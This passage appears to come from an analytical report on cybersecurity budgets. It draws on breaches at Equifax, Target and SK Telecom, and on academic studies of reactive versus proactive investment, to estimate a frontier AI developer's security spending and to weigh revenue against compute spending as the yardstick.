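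Finextra blamed a previously unknown flaw in the bank's website, but The New York Times had reported in December 2014 that the hackers used an employee's stolen password on a server where the bank had neglected to require a second login step. If the newspaper was right, JPMorgan had missed a cheap protection that it used elsewhere. Fixing one server costs almost nothing, though, so the extra $250 million a year must have paid for other things, and the breach is weak evidence of whether the bank should have bought those earlier.

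Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, is a clearer case of neglect. In March 2017 a fix came out for a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. Equifax told its staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but they missed a website where consumers disputed errors in their records. Hackers broke in through that website in May and took data on about 147 million people. Equifax didn't notice until late July because it had let a certificate expire, which disabled a tool that inspected encrypted traffic. SDM Magazine lists other failings that the Federal Trade Commission alleged, such as storing passwords in plain text and not separating databases.

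In 2015, Equifax's own auditors had found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that the company had not fixed. Installing patches was possible and affordable, and the audit had shown that it was needed, so Equifax meets all the conditions for underinvestment in patching.

Its total security budget had been sizable, though. Richard Smith, the chief executive who left after the breach, told Congress that Equifax had spent about $250 million on security over three years. That is about $83 million a year, or 2.6% of its 2016 revenue, nearly three times Bank of America's share today. Judged by share of revenue, Equifax would have seemed to be doing well compared with other companies.

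In 2019 Equifax agreed to a settlement of up to $700 million. Security Magazine reported that Equifax also had to spend at least $1 billion on "data security and related technology" over five years, with an independent assessor checking its compliance. That minimum averages $200 million a year, more than twice its earlier yearly spending, but new computer systems could count toward it even if Equifax bought them partly for other reasons. Equifax also negotiated the figure with regulators, so it is not evidence that the company itself had come to think it should spend that much.

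The best-known figure from Target's response is even weaker evidence of earlier underinvestment. In late 2013, hackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the retailer's network and then reached its cash registers. They took 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Target had begun installing a $1.6 million detection tool six months earlier. The tool raised alarms, but Target didn't act on them in time.

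eWeek's *Target Breach Price Check* (2014) reported that Target took a charge of $148 million for the breach in a single quarter. Its costs for 2013 and 2014 came to about $252 million, of which it expected insurers to pay $90 million. This money went mostly on claims, investigations and lawyers, and a company that included it in its security budget would seem to have improved its defenses far more than it had.

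In February 2014, Target (2014) announced a $100 million effort to bring chip-based payment cards to its stores by early 2015, more than six months earlier than planned. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told senators in written answers that Target had been working toward these cards "for years". If the money could otherwise have earned 8% a year, spending it six months early cost about $4 million. Card companies had announced that shops without chip readers would bear more of the cost of fraud from October 2015.

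Chip cards make stolen card numbers harder to use, but they don't keep hackers out of a network. SecurityWeek lists the changes that did address the break-in: better monitoring, stronger separation between parts of the network, and software that lets only approved programs run on cash registers. Target does not appear to have published what these measures cost. Because the measures were available before 2013, they are better evidence of underinvestment than the $100 million is.

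### A recent case with rivals to compare

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, disclosed in April 2025 that hackers had stolen SIM card data. Investigators traced the attack to August 2021 and found that some 27 million subscriber identifiers had leaked, according to Daum's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korea faults SK Telecom in historic breach, orders security overhaul* that the hackers had exploited plain-text passwords.

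South Korea makes the carriers' security spending public, which allows a better comparison than the American cases do. The figures below come from Yun's *Three Major Telecom Companies Invested 367.5 Billion Won in Information Security*.

| Carrier | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in spending | Growth in security staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and SK Broadband | 93.3 billion won | 143.4 billion won | 53.7% | 56.0% |
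| KT | 125.0 billion won | 127.5 billion won | 2% | 9.3% |
| LG Uplus | 82.8 billion won | 96.6 billion won | 16.7% | 19.9% |

The two rivals together raised their spending by about 8%. If SK Telecom had done the same, it would have spent about 101 billion won in 2025, so the breach probably accounts for most of the other 43 billion won it spent, or roughly $30 million. This could be an underestimate, because its rivals may also have spent more because of the breach.

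In its July 2025 plan, SK Telecom promised to invest 700 billion won over five years and to double its security team. The five years include 2025, according to Edaily, which leaves about 139 billion won for each of the other four. The company seems to plan to keep its spending at the new level rather than raise it further. By the end of 2025, the team had grown from 337 to 526 people, a little over halfway to doubling.

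Government involvement makes it hard to tell how much of this was SK Telecom's own choice. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the government ordered the company to increase its security staff and investment, and the company announced its plan the day the order was made. Regulators later fined it 134.8 billion won, a penalty it has challenged in court.

One-time costs were nearly 18 times the increase in yearly security spending. Asia Business Daily reported a charge of about 250 billion won for replacing SIM cards and compensating shops, and the company offered customers discounts and other benefits worth another 500 billion. With the fine, these come to about 885 billion won.

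Even without the spending surge, there is a strong case that SK Telecom had underinvested in security. The government said that the company had stored important SIM keys unencrypted, while KT and LG Uplus encrypted theirs. SK Telecom had also found malware on its servers in February 2022 and failed to report it as the law required, according to Lokmat Times' *SK Telecom to be fined for late data breach report*. A thorough investigation at the time might have exposed the hackers three years before the data leaked.

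A bigger budget might not have been enough, however. KT spent a third more than SK Telecom in 2024, yet PIPC, South Korea's privacy regulator, found malware on 38 of KT's servers too.

### What most companies do after a breach

These four companies are famous partly because their breaches were so large. Most companies that suffer a breach don't increase their security spending. In UK government surveys from 2018 to 2020, 722 organizations described their most disruptive breach of the past year, and only 4.2% said they had responded by spending more on security (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023, *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*).

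Many of these breaches had cost less than £5,000, so a small response was often reasonable. Costlier breaches were more likely to lead to higher spending. The surveys sorted costs into 12 bands, and each step up multiplied the odds of an increase by about 1.27. An organization with a 4% chance of spending more after a breach costing £1,000–5,000 would have about a 10% chance after one costing £50,000–100,000. The link between a breach's cost and higher spending was much stronger when an outsider had discovered the breach, perhaps because the organization then learned that it couldn't detect attacks itself. But only about 30 organizations raised their spending, so these estimates are imprecise.

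In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) matched public records of breaches in the United States with online job advertisements and compared breached companies with others over time. A breach raised the chance that a company would advertise a cybersecurity job by about two percentage points, with the largest effect three months after the announcement. Losses of paper records had no such effect, which makes it more likely that the digital breaches caused the hiring. The response was small, since the average company's extra demand for security, legal and public relations staff was worth about $62,000 a year in wages.

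After a breach, companies became more likely to advertise for security staff, and their likelihood of advertising for lawyers and public relations staff rose by about as much. This suggests that part of the response is meant to protect the company's image. When a breach drew heavy news coverage and many online searches, companies shifted their job ads toward security. Bana and colleagues see this as evidence that public scrutiny works, though the breaches that attract attention may also be the ones that reveal the worst weaknesses.

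It is less clear whether companies need to reassure customers. MPR News' *The Target data breach, one year later* (2014) reported that a main measure of Target's sales fell by almost 3% in the holiday quarter. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no fall in revenue at 302 stores after another retailer's breach. If customers rarely leave, a company may lose little from a breach even when the people whose data it held lose a lot. Its security spending could then be about right for its owners but too low for everyone else.

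Laws that force companies to disclose breaches are meant to make them invest in security before a breach happens. California passed the first such US law in 2002. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, tested its effect by checking the age of the web server software at 213,810 companies. He compared companies based in California with those elsewhere, before and after the law. The law made Californian companies' software only 1.8–2.8% newer, or about ten days on average. Updating web servers is just one part of security, so the law may have had larger effects that he didn't measure.

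Studies of later disclosure laws have found mixed results. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies were more likely to increase security investment after states passed these laws. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Both findings could be correct if the extra investment was small or spent on the wrong measures, or if the laws also revealed breaches that companies would once have hidden.

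### Is it better to invest before an attack?

The best-known evidence for investing early comes from hospitals. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security measures that hospitals bought before any breach with those they bought in response to one. The data, described in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013), covered 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Early investments were associated with fewer later failures and were more cost-effective than reactive ones, but they worked less well when outside pressure had prompted them.

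This doesn't prove that timing made the difference. A hospital that buys protection before it has to is probably better run in other ways, and one that has just been breached may have older systems that are harder to defend. Both would make early investment look more effective than it is.

Buying more security doesn't reliably prevent breaches either. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals benefited when they built security into their daily work, but not when they adopted it mainly for show. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 listed US companies for eight years, also found that investing in security measures alone may not prevent breaches. Target's ignored alarms fit this finding.

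There is also a serious argument for delaying some security spending. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled a company that faces 25 possible attacks and doesn't know exactly which would be cheapest for the attacker. At a moderate level of uncertainty, a company with only one chance to invest buys 12 defenses. A company that can invest again later buys nine at first, then adds more as attacks reveal where it needs them.

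| Result at moderate uncertainty | One chance to invest | Can invest again later |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses bought at the start | 12 | 9 |
| Rounds with an attack | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Return on security spending | 31.2% | 52.8% |

The company that waits suffers more attacks but wastes less money on defenses it doesn't need. Its spending would rise after each attack even though it had planned well from the start. The model assumes that each attack costs $25,000 against an asset worth $1 million, so the company can afford a few attacks while it learns which defenses it needs. The model also leaves out harm to anyone else.

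### The breaches nobody sees

Case studies can exaggerate how often companies spend too little, because they cover breaches that happened and leave out those that were prevented. Gordon pointed out that the better a company's security is, the fewer losses it observes. A company that spent heavily and stopped every attack looks much like one that spent little and was lucky.

Suppose 100 companies spend enough on security and have a 2% yearly chance of a serious breach, while another 100 spend too little and have a 4% chance. In an average year, two companies from the first group and four from the second suffer breaches. All six then raise their budgets. Someone who took every surge as proof of underinvestment would be wrong in two of the six cases.

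Very bad outcomes are missing from the record too. A small company that went out of business after an attack can't report higher spending the next year, and a company that never noticed a theft has no reason to change its budget. The remaining cases are mostly large companies that noticed the breach, survived it and had the money to respond, so recovery may look more normal than it is.

### An asset that thieves need to steal only once

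Learning from attacks works only if the company can survive them and try again. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who keeps moving money toward the routes attackers use can eventually do almost as well as one who planned the best fixed defense in advance. The proof assumes that the defender can move money freely and that no single attack is catastrophic.

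Barth and colleagues' formula limits how much more an attacker can gain on average against the defender who learns. For a system with 1,000 possible attack steps, all equally hard to defend, the limit is about 27% of the defender's budget after 100 attacks and 2% after 10,000. After one attack it is almost ten times the budget, which is too high to offer any protection. They say their approach doesn't suit catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson.

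A theft of model weights is close to that situation. A developer could protect its next model better after losing one, but it couldn't get the stolen weights back. It also might not learn anything if the thieves went unnoticed, as SK Telecom's hackers did for more than three years.

Firms also have less incentive to spend on security when a loss can happen only once and their security depends on others. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) explains why, using the example of airlines that transfer bags to each other. An airline gains less from screening its own bags if a bomb could still arrive in a bag from a careless partner.

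The same reasoning applies to a developer that shares its weights with a cloud provider. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and its own systems create a 10% chance of one. Removing that risk would be worth up to $200 million. If there is also a 30% chance that someone steals the weights through the provider, the developer's defenses make a difference only in the other 70% of cases, and removing the risk from its own systems is worth up to $140 million. The developer could rationally spend less because its partner is insecure, although both would be better off if both fixed their systems.

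Developers therefore have to learn from near misses, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they tightened security after incidents in 2026. A developer could record how many barriers intruders and hired testers get past each year. Suppose its weights are behind four barriers, and in one year 20 attackers get past the first, five past the second, one past the third and none past the fourth. The second and third barriers each stopped 75–80% of the attackers who reached them. If the fourth is about as effective, the developer should expect roughly one theft every four or five years, even though it has never had one.

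This estimate is crude because so few attackers reach the last barrier, and because it includes only attackers the developer noticed. A skilled state team might pass all four barriers without setting off an alarm. A simulated attack that starts just outside the fourth barrier would give better evidence of how strong that barrier is.

Companies benefit from near misses only if they look for them. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* used a simulation to show how companies that invest only after incidents can lose sight of their risks. A company with poor monitoring sees few incidents, concludes that it is safe and so doesn't improve its monitoring. SK Telecom may have made a similar mistake in 2022, when it found malware but missed the larger attack.

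Firms can also learn from other companies' losses, but the record is discouraging. Dimon's April 2014 letter cited Target's breach as a warning, yet hackers got into JPMorgan within months. KT raised its security spending by only 2% in the year of SK Telecom's breach, although much of its budget was probably fixed before the news came out. Frontier AI developers have even less evidence to learn from, since none has publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights.

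If developers shared near misses privately, they would have more examples to learn from. Gordon and colleagues, in a paper included in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), argue that shared information makes companies less uncertain about what an investment is worth and so less inclined to put it off. But each company still has a reason to say little about its own failures while learning from everyone else's. A regulator or industry group could address this by giving reports only to developers that submit their own.

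## How do frontier AI developers compare when all are put on the same measures?

Anthropic probably spends between $210 million and $1.1 billion a year on security, with a middle estimate of $475 million. These figures rest on guesses about pay and staffing, so they could easily be wrong. By these figures, Anthropic spends far more on security per employee than the large banks do, but it could spend a larger or smaller share of its revenue than they do. Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published both a staffing forecast for security and its payroll costs, so a similar estimate for OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be mostly guesswork.

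### Estimating Anthropic's budget

The estimate turns headcount into a budget with the method described earlier:

budget = employees × security headcount share × yearly cost per security employee ÷ payroll share of the security budget

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The estimate uses headcount shares of 5%, 7.5% and 10%, which are the ends and midpoint of the range that Anthropic expected to need for ASL-3 security.

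Pay is harder to estimate. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026 and a workforce of about 940 at the end of 2024. Anthropic's average headcount in that half-year was roughly 3,300 to 4,100, depending on how steadily it grew from 940 to 5,300. At 3,700, each employee cost about $1.7 million a year. *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) puts the median total pay of a US chief information security officer at $397,000, less than a quarter of what Anthropic spends per employee.

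Most of that $1.7 million is stock. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million becomes an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion if stock pay and non-cash charitable gifts are excluded. Stock pay was therefore at most $2.3 billion, and it was at least $1.9 billion because it had risen by that much in a year. Other personnel costs were between $450,000 and $680,000 per employee a year.

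The low estimate uses $450,000, which excludes stock. The high estimate uses the full company average, and the middle estimate uses half that average, on the guess that security engineers get much less stock than the most sought-after researchers.

In the 2026 IANS survey, pay made up 37% of the average security budget. In the 2023 survey, it made up 47% at companies that run everything in the cloud, according to Security Magazine's *Report shows cybersecurity budgets increased 6% for 2022-2023 cycle* (2023). Neither figure suits a company that pays its security staff this much, so the estimate adds $340,000 per security employee for software, outsourcing and other items. An ordinary company that pays $200,000 per security employee would spend that amount on them.

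| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 | Disclosed |
| Security headcount share | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | Anthropic's 2025 forecast |
| Yearly cost per security employee | $450,000 | $850,000 | $1.7 million | Company-wide costs, plus a guess about stock |
| Payroll share | 57% | 71% | 83% | Survey average, adjusted for high pay |
| Security budget | $210 million | $475 million | $1.1 billion | Result |

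Without the adjustment for pay, the three results would be $320 million, $915 million and $2.4 billion. The $2.4 billion figure would mean Anthropic spends $2.9 million per security employee on software and other items, which is hard to believe.

The next table starts from the middle estimate and changes one input at a time. When the cost per employee changes, the payroll share changes with it.

| Input changed | Range | Resulting budget |
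|---|---|---|
| Cost per security employee | $450,000 to $1.7 million | $315–815 million |
| Payroll share | 85% to 47% | $400–720 million |
| Security headcount share | 5% to 10% | $315–635 million |

The estimate depends most on pay, so the largest uncertainty is how much Anthropic's stock is worth to its security engineers. The payroll share would matter about as much if the survey's figure of 37% turned out to be right.

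If half of the people counted in the middle estimate do "security-adjacent" work rather than core security work, the estimated budget falls to about $240 million.

Jones reported that companies with over $10 billion in revenue spend more than $30 million on security. The middle estimate for Anthropic is about 16 times that $30 million. This rough comparison suggests that the estimate may be high, or that Anthropic is unusual. Both could be partly true, since Anthropic does have unusually expensive staff and face unusually capable attackers.

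The estimate also leaves out the time Anthropic loses to security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic put off the main stage of training a new base model for over a month while it strengthened its protections against weight theft. The company spends about $1.5 billion a month on computing and infrastructure. If a tenth of its computers had stood idle for that month, it would have wasted around $150 million, nearly a third of the middle estimate. Anthropic may well have found other work for them, but it would still have lost a month relative to its competitors.

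### The sectors side by side

EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was more than $6.6 million per employee, or about $35 billion in total. The table uses that revenue for Anthropic and figures from earlier sections for everyone else. Empty cells mean no usable figure exists.

| Organization | Security headcount share | Share of revenue or agency budget | Security spending per employee | Attacker planned for | Who pays | Quality of evidence |
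|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5–10%, with related work | 0.6–3.1% | $40,000–205,000 | Criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks | Customers and investors | Weak: outside estimate |
| Average company, all industries | 0.9–1.5%, smaller companies only | 0.69% | | Mostly criminals | Customers and owners | Fair: voluntary survey |
| Average technology company | | | | Mostly criminals | Customers and owners | Weak: share of IT budget only |
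| Large bank | 0.8–1.2% | 0.5–0.9% | $2,300–4,700 | Mostly criminals, some states | Customers and owners | Fair: rounded figures from executives |
| Defense contractor | | 0.6%, or 2.4% with Level 3 | | Foreign states | Mostly the government | Weak: invented company, official cost estimates |
| Nuclear weapons complex | About 4.5% or more | 6.3% | $26,700 | Armed attackers, spies, insiders | Taxpayers | Good: public budget |
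| Hyperscaler (Microsoft) | Just under 10%, counted as full-time work | 1.4%, with product work | $17,500, with product work | Criminals and states | Customers and owners | Weak: pledge and company reports |

The table has the least data for technology companies, which seem the natural comparison for an AI developer. It therefore uses the all-industry average in their place, although technology companies are known to spend more.

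That average is a high benchmark, since the typical company spends less. RH-ISAC and IANS's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) puts the median retail or hospitality company in its lowest bracket, 0–0.5% of revenue, below the 0.75% average. Companies reported brackets rather than exact figures, and the average was calculated from the bracket midpoints, so the report cautions against treating the results as exact.

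### What each sector's ratio would imply

Applying these ratios to Anthropic gives the security budget it would have if it spent like each of the other organizations. The results based on headcount share use the middle estimate's total cost of $1.2 million per security employee. The results based on technology spending use Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending of $17.9 billion a year, based on the first half of 2026. The bank row uses JPMorgan's 2019 figure for headcount share and Bank of America's figures for everything else.

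| Ratio taken from | By revenue or agency budget | By spending per employee | By headcount share | By technology spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average company | $240 million | | $57 million | $2.0 billion |
| Average technology company | | | | $4.5 billion |
| Large bank | $315 million | $25 million | $76 million | $1.4 billion |
| Defense contractor, Level 2 | $200 million | | | |
| Defense contractor, Level 3 | $840 million | | | |
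| Nuclear weapons complex | $2.2 billion | $140 million | $285 million | $4.1 billion |
| Hyperscaler (Microsoft) | $490 million | $93 million | $610 million | |

The implied budgets for one company run from $25 million to $4.5 billion, a 180-fold spread. The choice of measure affects the estimate more than the choice of sector does. Bank of America's spending implies a budget of $25 million, $315 million or $1.4 billion depending on the measure, a 55-fold spread. The highest figure in the revenue column, which has the most entries, is only 11 times the lowest.

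The nuclear complex has no revenue, so its 6.3% is a share of its total spending. This makes little difference to the comparison with Anthropic, whose operating expenses were close to its revenue in the first half of 2026.

The measures disagree so much because Anthropic has far fewer employees and spends far more on technology, relative to its revenue, than a bank does. Bank of America brings in about $530,000 in revenue per employee, and Anthropic brings in 12 times as much. If both spent $4,700 per employee on security, Anthropic would spend a twelfth as large a share of its revenue on security as the bank. But Anthropic spends over half its revenue on computing and infrastructure, while the bank spends 11.5% of its revenue on technology. If both spent the same share of their technology budgets on security, Anthropic would spend a much larger share of its revenue on security than the bank.

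### What survives the poor data

A frontier developer's security effort can be large relative to its headcount but small relative to its revenue. In the low estimate, security staff make up at least four times as large a share of employees at Anthropic as at JPMorgan, and Anthropic spends more than eight times as much on security per employee as Bank of America. Yet it spends 0.6% of its revenue on security, less than Bank of America's 0.9%.

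The lead over the banks in spending per employee remains even under harsh assumptions. If only 2.5% of Anthropic's staff do core security work and each is paid an ordinary $200,000, the budget would be about $72 million, or $13,500 per employee, which is still nearly three times Bank of America's figure. That budget would be only 0.2% of revenue, lower than any other share in the table of sectors.

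Anthropic also seems to spend a smaller share of its money on security than the nuclear weapons complex, which spends 6.3%, about twice the high estimate of 3.1% for Anthropic. But the 6.3% includes guards and fences. The complex spends 2.0% on protecting information, which is between the middle estimate of 1.4% for Anthropic and the high one, so the data can't show which of them spends a larger share on that.

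Nor can the data rank Anthropic against Microsoft, whose figures include part-time and product work.

### Errors that could reverse the ranking

Several of the comparisons would reverse if one assumption were wrong. For example, if Anthropic paid its security staff $200,000 each, the middle estimate of its security spending would fall from $475 million to $215 million, or from 1.4% of revenue to 0.6%. Anthropic would then rank below Bank of America instead of above it, with the same staff. More than half of the middle estimate comes from the higher pay at AI companies, although higher pay may attract better engineers.

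Counting engineers who do security part time could even reverse the headcount comparison. In 2026, Bank of America had about 3,000 of its own technical staff working on patches, equal to 1.4% of its workforce, and few of them would appear in a count of its security team. Adding that 1.4% to JPMorgan's 1.2% gives 2.6% for a hypothetical bank that counted everyone. That is slightly more than the 2.5% Anthropic would have if half of its 5% did only security-adjacent work and were left out. This comparison puts Anthropic at a disadvantage because it counts part-time work only at the bank, but analysts can easily make that mistake when each company chooses its own definition.

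Counting the security costs that cloud providers carry would instead raise Anthropic's estimate. If 1% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill pays for its providers' security, that adds about $180 million a year. The low estimate would rise from 0.6% of revenue to 1.1%, above Bank of America's share. Banks rent computers too, but the same adjustment would raise their figures less because computing is a much smaller part of their costs.

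AI agents make headcount a less reliable measure of how much security work a company does. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude now produces about 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. An automated tool reviews new projects for security problems, and Clinton says it saved most of the application security team's time. Other agents check code as engineers submit it, and the share of submissions that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. When an alarm goes off, Claude reads the logs and looks for the cause, but a separate system with a human reviewer has to approve any fix.

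Anthropic made its 5–10% forecast in May 2025, before much of this automation, so it may now need fewer people for the same protection. But it also has more to protect, since its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Clinton expects scanning costs to grow with the volume of code, though the cost of each scan should fall.

The cost of running security agents may not appear in the security budget. If these agents used 0.5% of Anthropic's computing, they would cost about $90 million a year, the same as 75 security employees would cost in the middle estimate.

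Revenue growth can reverse a ranking by share of revenue even if security spending per employee stays the same. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $1.4 million in the 12 months to September 2025 and $6.6 million a year later. If it had spent $40,000 per employee on security in both years, its security spending would have fallen from 2.9% of revenue, three times Bank of America's share, to 0.6%, two-thirds of Bank of America's share.

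Security spending as a share of revenue also depends on which months of revenue are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and called that a slowdown. Four quarters at that level would total $67 billion, which would lower the middle estimate of security spending from 1.4% of revenue to 0.7%. Ordinary companies have a milder version of this problem, with 47% of CISOs in the 2025 IANS survey saying their company's revenue had grown faster than their security budget.

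## Is share of revenue or share of compute spending the better yardstick?

Compute spending is the better yardstick for comparing frontier AI developers with each other, because it usually rises before revenue does and even a developer with nothing to sell spends money on compute. Revenue is better for comparing them with banks and other companies, and it is harder to manipulate. Neither measures how much security a developer needs, and the two can rank developers differently. In 2026, a security spending target of 1% of revenue would require more spending from Anthropic than from OpenAI, while a target of 1% of compute spending would probably require more from OpenAI.

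### What 1% comes to

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is slightly above the $16.8 billion first reported. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which summarizes the same amended prospectus as Rijo, puts compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at $9.86 billion.

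OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, paying out that much more than it takes in. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes the figure to people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI also expects $35 billion in revenue, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). In 2025 it burned $8 billion and had revenue of about $13 billion, according to 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026).

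OpenAI doesn't publish its compute spending, but adding its revenue to its cash burn gives total spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (Awesome Capital, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that compute made up 57–70% of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers. If OpenAI's share is similar, it will spend roughly $46–56 billion on compute.

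| 1% of | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January–September | $25 million | $332 million | 13-fold |
| Anthropic's compute spending, January–September | $44 million | $188 million | 4.3-fold |
| OpenAI's revenue, full year | $130 million | $350 million | 2.7-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending, full year (estimate) | $120–150 million | $460–560 million | 3.8-fold |

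The stricter yardstick for Anthropic changed from compute spending in 2025 to revenue in 2026. The company spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and 57 cents a year later. A company that chooses its own yardstick could pick the easier one each year.

If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, 1% of its revenue for 2026 will be about $500 million, compared with $350 million for OpenAI. But 1% of Anthropic's compute spending would be about $290 million, well below the estimate for OpenAI.

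Developers also sign contracts to buy computing years in advance. Anthropic's October prospectus gave no total for these contracts, which is presumably why estimates differed, with Mowshowitz putting them at roughly $800 billion and others at $750 billion. The November amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Sacra's breakdown shows when the payments are due.

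| Period | Commitments | Average per year | 1% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion | $700 million |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion | $300 million |

The drop after 2030 is there because Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of its contracts for those years, not because it plans to shrink. Dividing the $895 billion evenly over 19 years would put 1% at about $470 million a year, which is too low for 2028 and can't be used to estimate 2040. Averaging OpenAI's deals, worth about $750 billion through 2030, has the same problem. The average from 2026 is $150 billion a year, nearly twice what OpenAI is paying out for everything this year, so most of the payments must come later.

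The gap between the two yardsticks is largest at a laboratory with investors but few or no customers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. Suppose a similar laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on compute and has $5 million in sales. One percent of its revenue is $50,000, which wouldn't pay for one security engineer, while one percent of its compute spending is $15 million, or three times its revenue.

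### The case for revenue

Auditors check a company's annual revenue, though usually not quarterly figures like Anthropic's, and executives who lie to investors about revenue can go to prison. Nearly every company has revenue, so a board can use it to compare a developer's security spending with a bank's or a retailer's. Revenue also grows with the number of customers, and so roughly with the amount of customer data a company has to protect.

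Another argument for revenue is that it shows what most businesses can afford, but it doesn't show what frontier developers can. OpenAI is paying out more than twice its revenue in 2026 and still had over $100 billion in cash at the end of September. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at that point, nearly four times its revenue for the previous 12 months. How much either company can spend on security depends at least as much on its investors as on its customers.

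### The case for compute spending

Compute spending shows how much a developer is trying to build. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year.

The same computers hold copies of the weights. A new data center adds technicians, network connections and suppliers that an attacker could use, even if the developer earns nothing from it.

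A compute ratio would also make it easy to fund security early. If a developer sets security spending at 1% of compute spending, a contract for a $5 billion computing cluster comes with $50 million for security, and the security team can start work while the cluster is under construction. Under a revenue ratio, the money would become available only after customers had started paying for models trained there.

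### How the two do on five tests

| Test | Revenue | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow the value of what a thief could take? | Loosely | Somewhat better, but it misses secrets |
| Does it move before the risk does? | Rarely | Usually, if it includes signed contracts |
| Is it stable? | No | More so, but it moves with chip prices |
| Is it hard to game? | Yes | Less so |
| Can it be compared across firms? | Yes, across most sectors | Only among AI developers, and roughly |

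A foreign state stealing a model wants its capabilities, which may have little to do with its sales. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos, its most dangerous model, which was probably bringing in less money than its ordinary models. Revenue can also fall without making the weights less valuable. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its rules. If it cut them all off, a security budget set as a share of revenue would shrink too.

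Compute spending has a different flaw, because it mixes training with serving customers. In the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion in compute spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. If two developers have equally good models and one has twice as many users, the one with more users will have the larger compute bill. It probably should spend somewhat more on security, since its weights are on more machines, but not twice as much.

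The larger problem is that compute is a poor measure of the secrets a developer holds. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in what models can do has come mainly from algorithmic progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the largest models may have used more.

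Training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million, or 0.35% of what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. This assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training and costs $2 an hour. The training would then take about 70 million chip-hours. Much of Anthropic's remaining compute spending pays for experiments, many of which produce techniques rather than a model for sale.

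If security spending is a fixed share of compute spending, a developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the computing power, and keeps the savings, can cut security just when it has a new secret to protect. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a compute ratio would require less security spending from it than from a less efficient competitor with the same abilities. Regulators have already had this problem with compute. McCandlish said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and Anthropic has suggested lowering it to 10²⁵.

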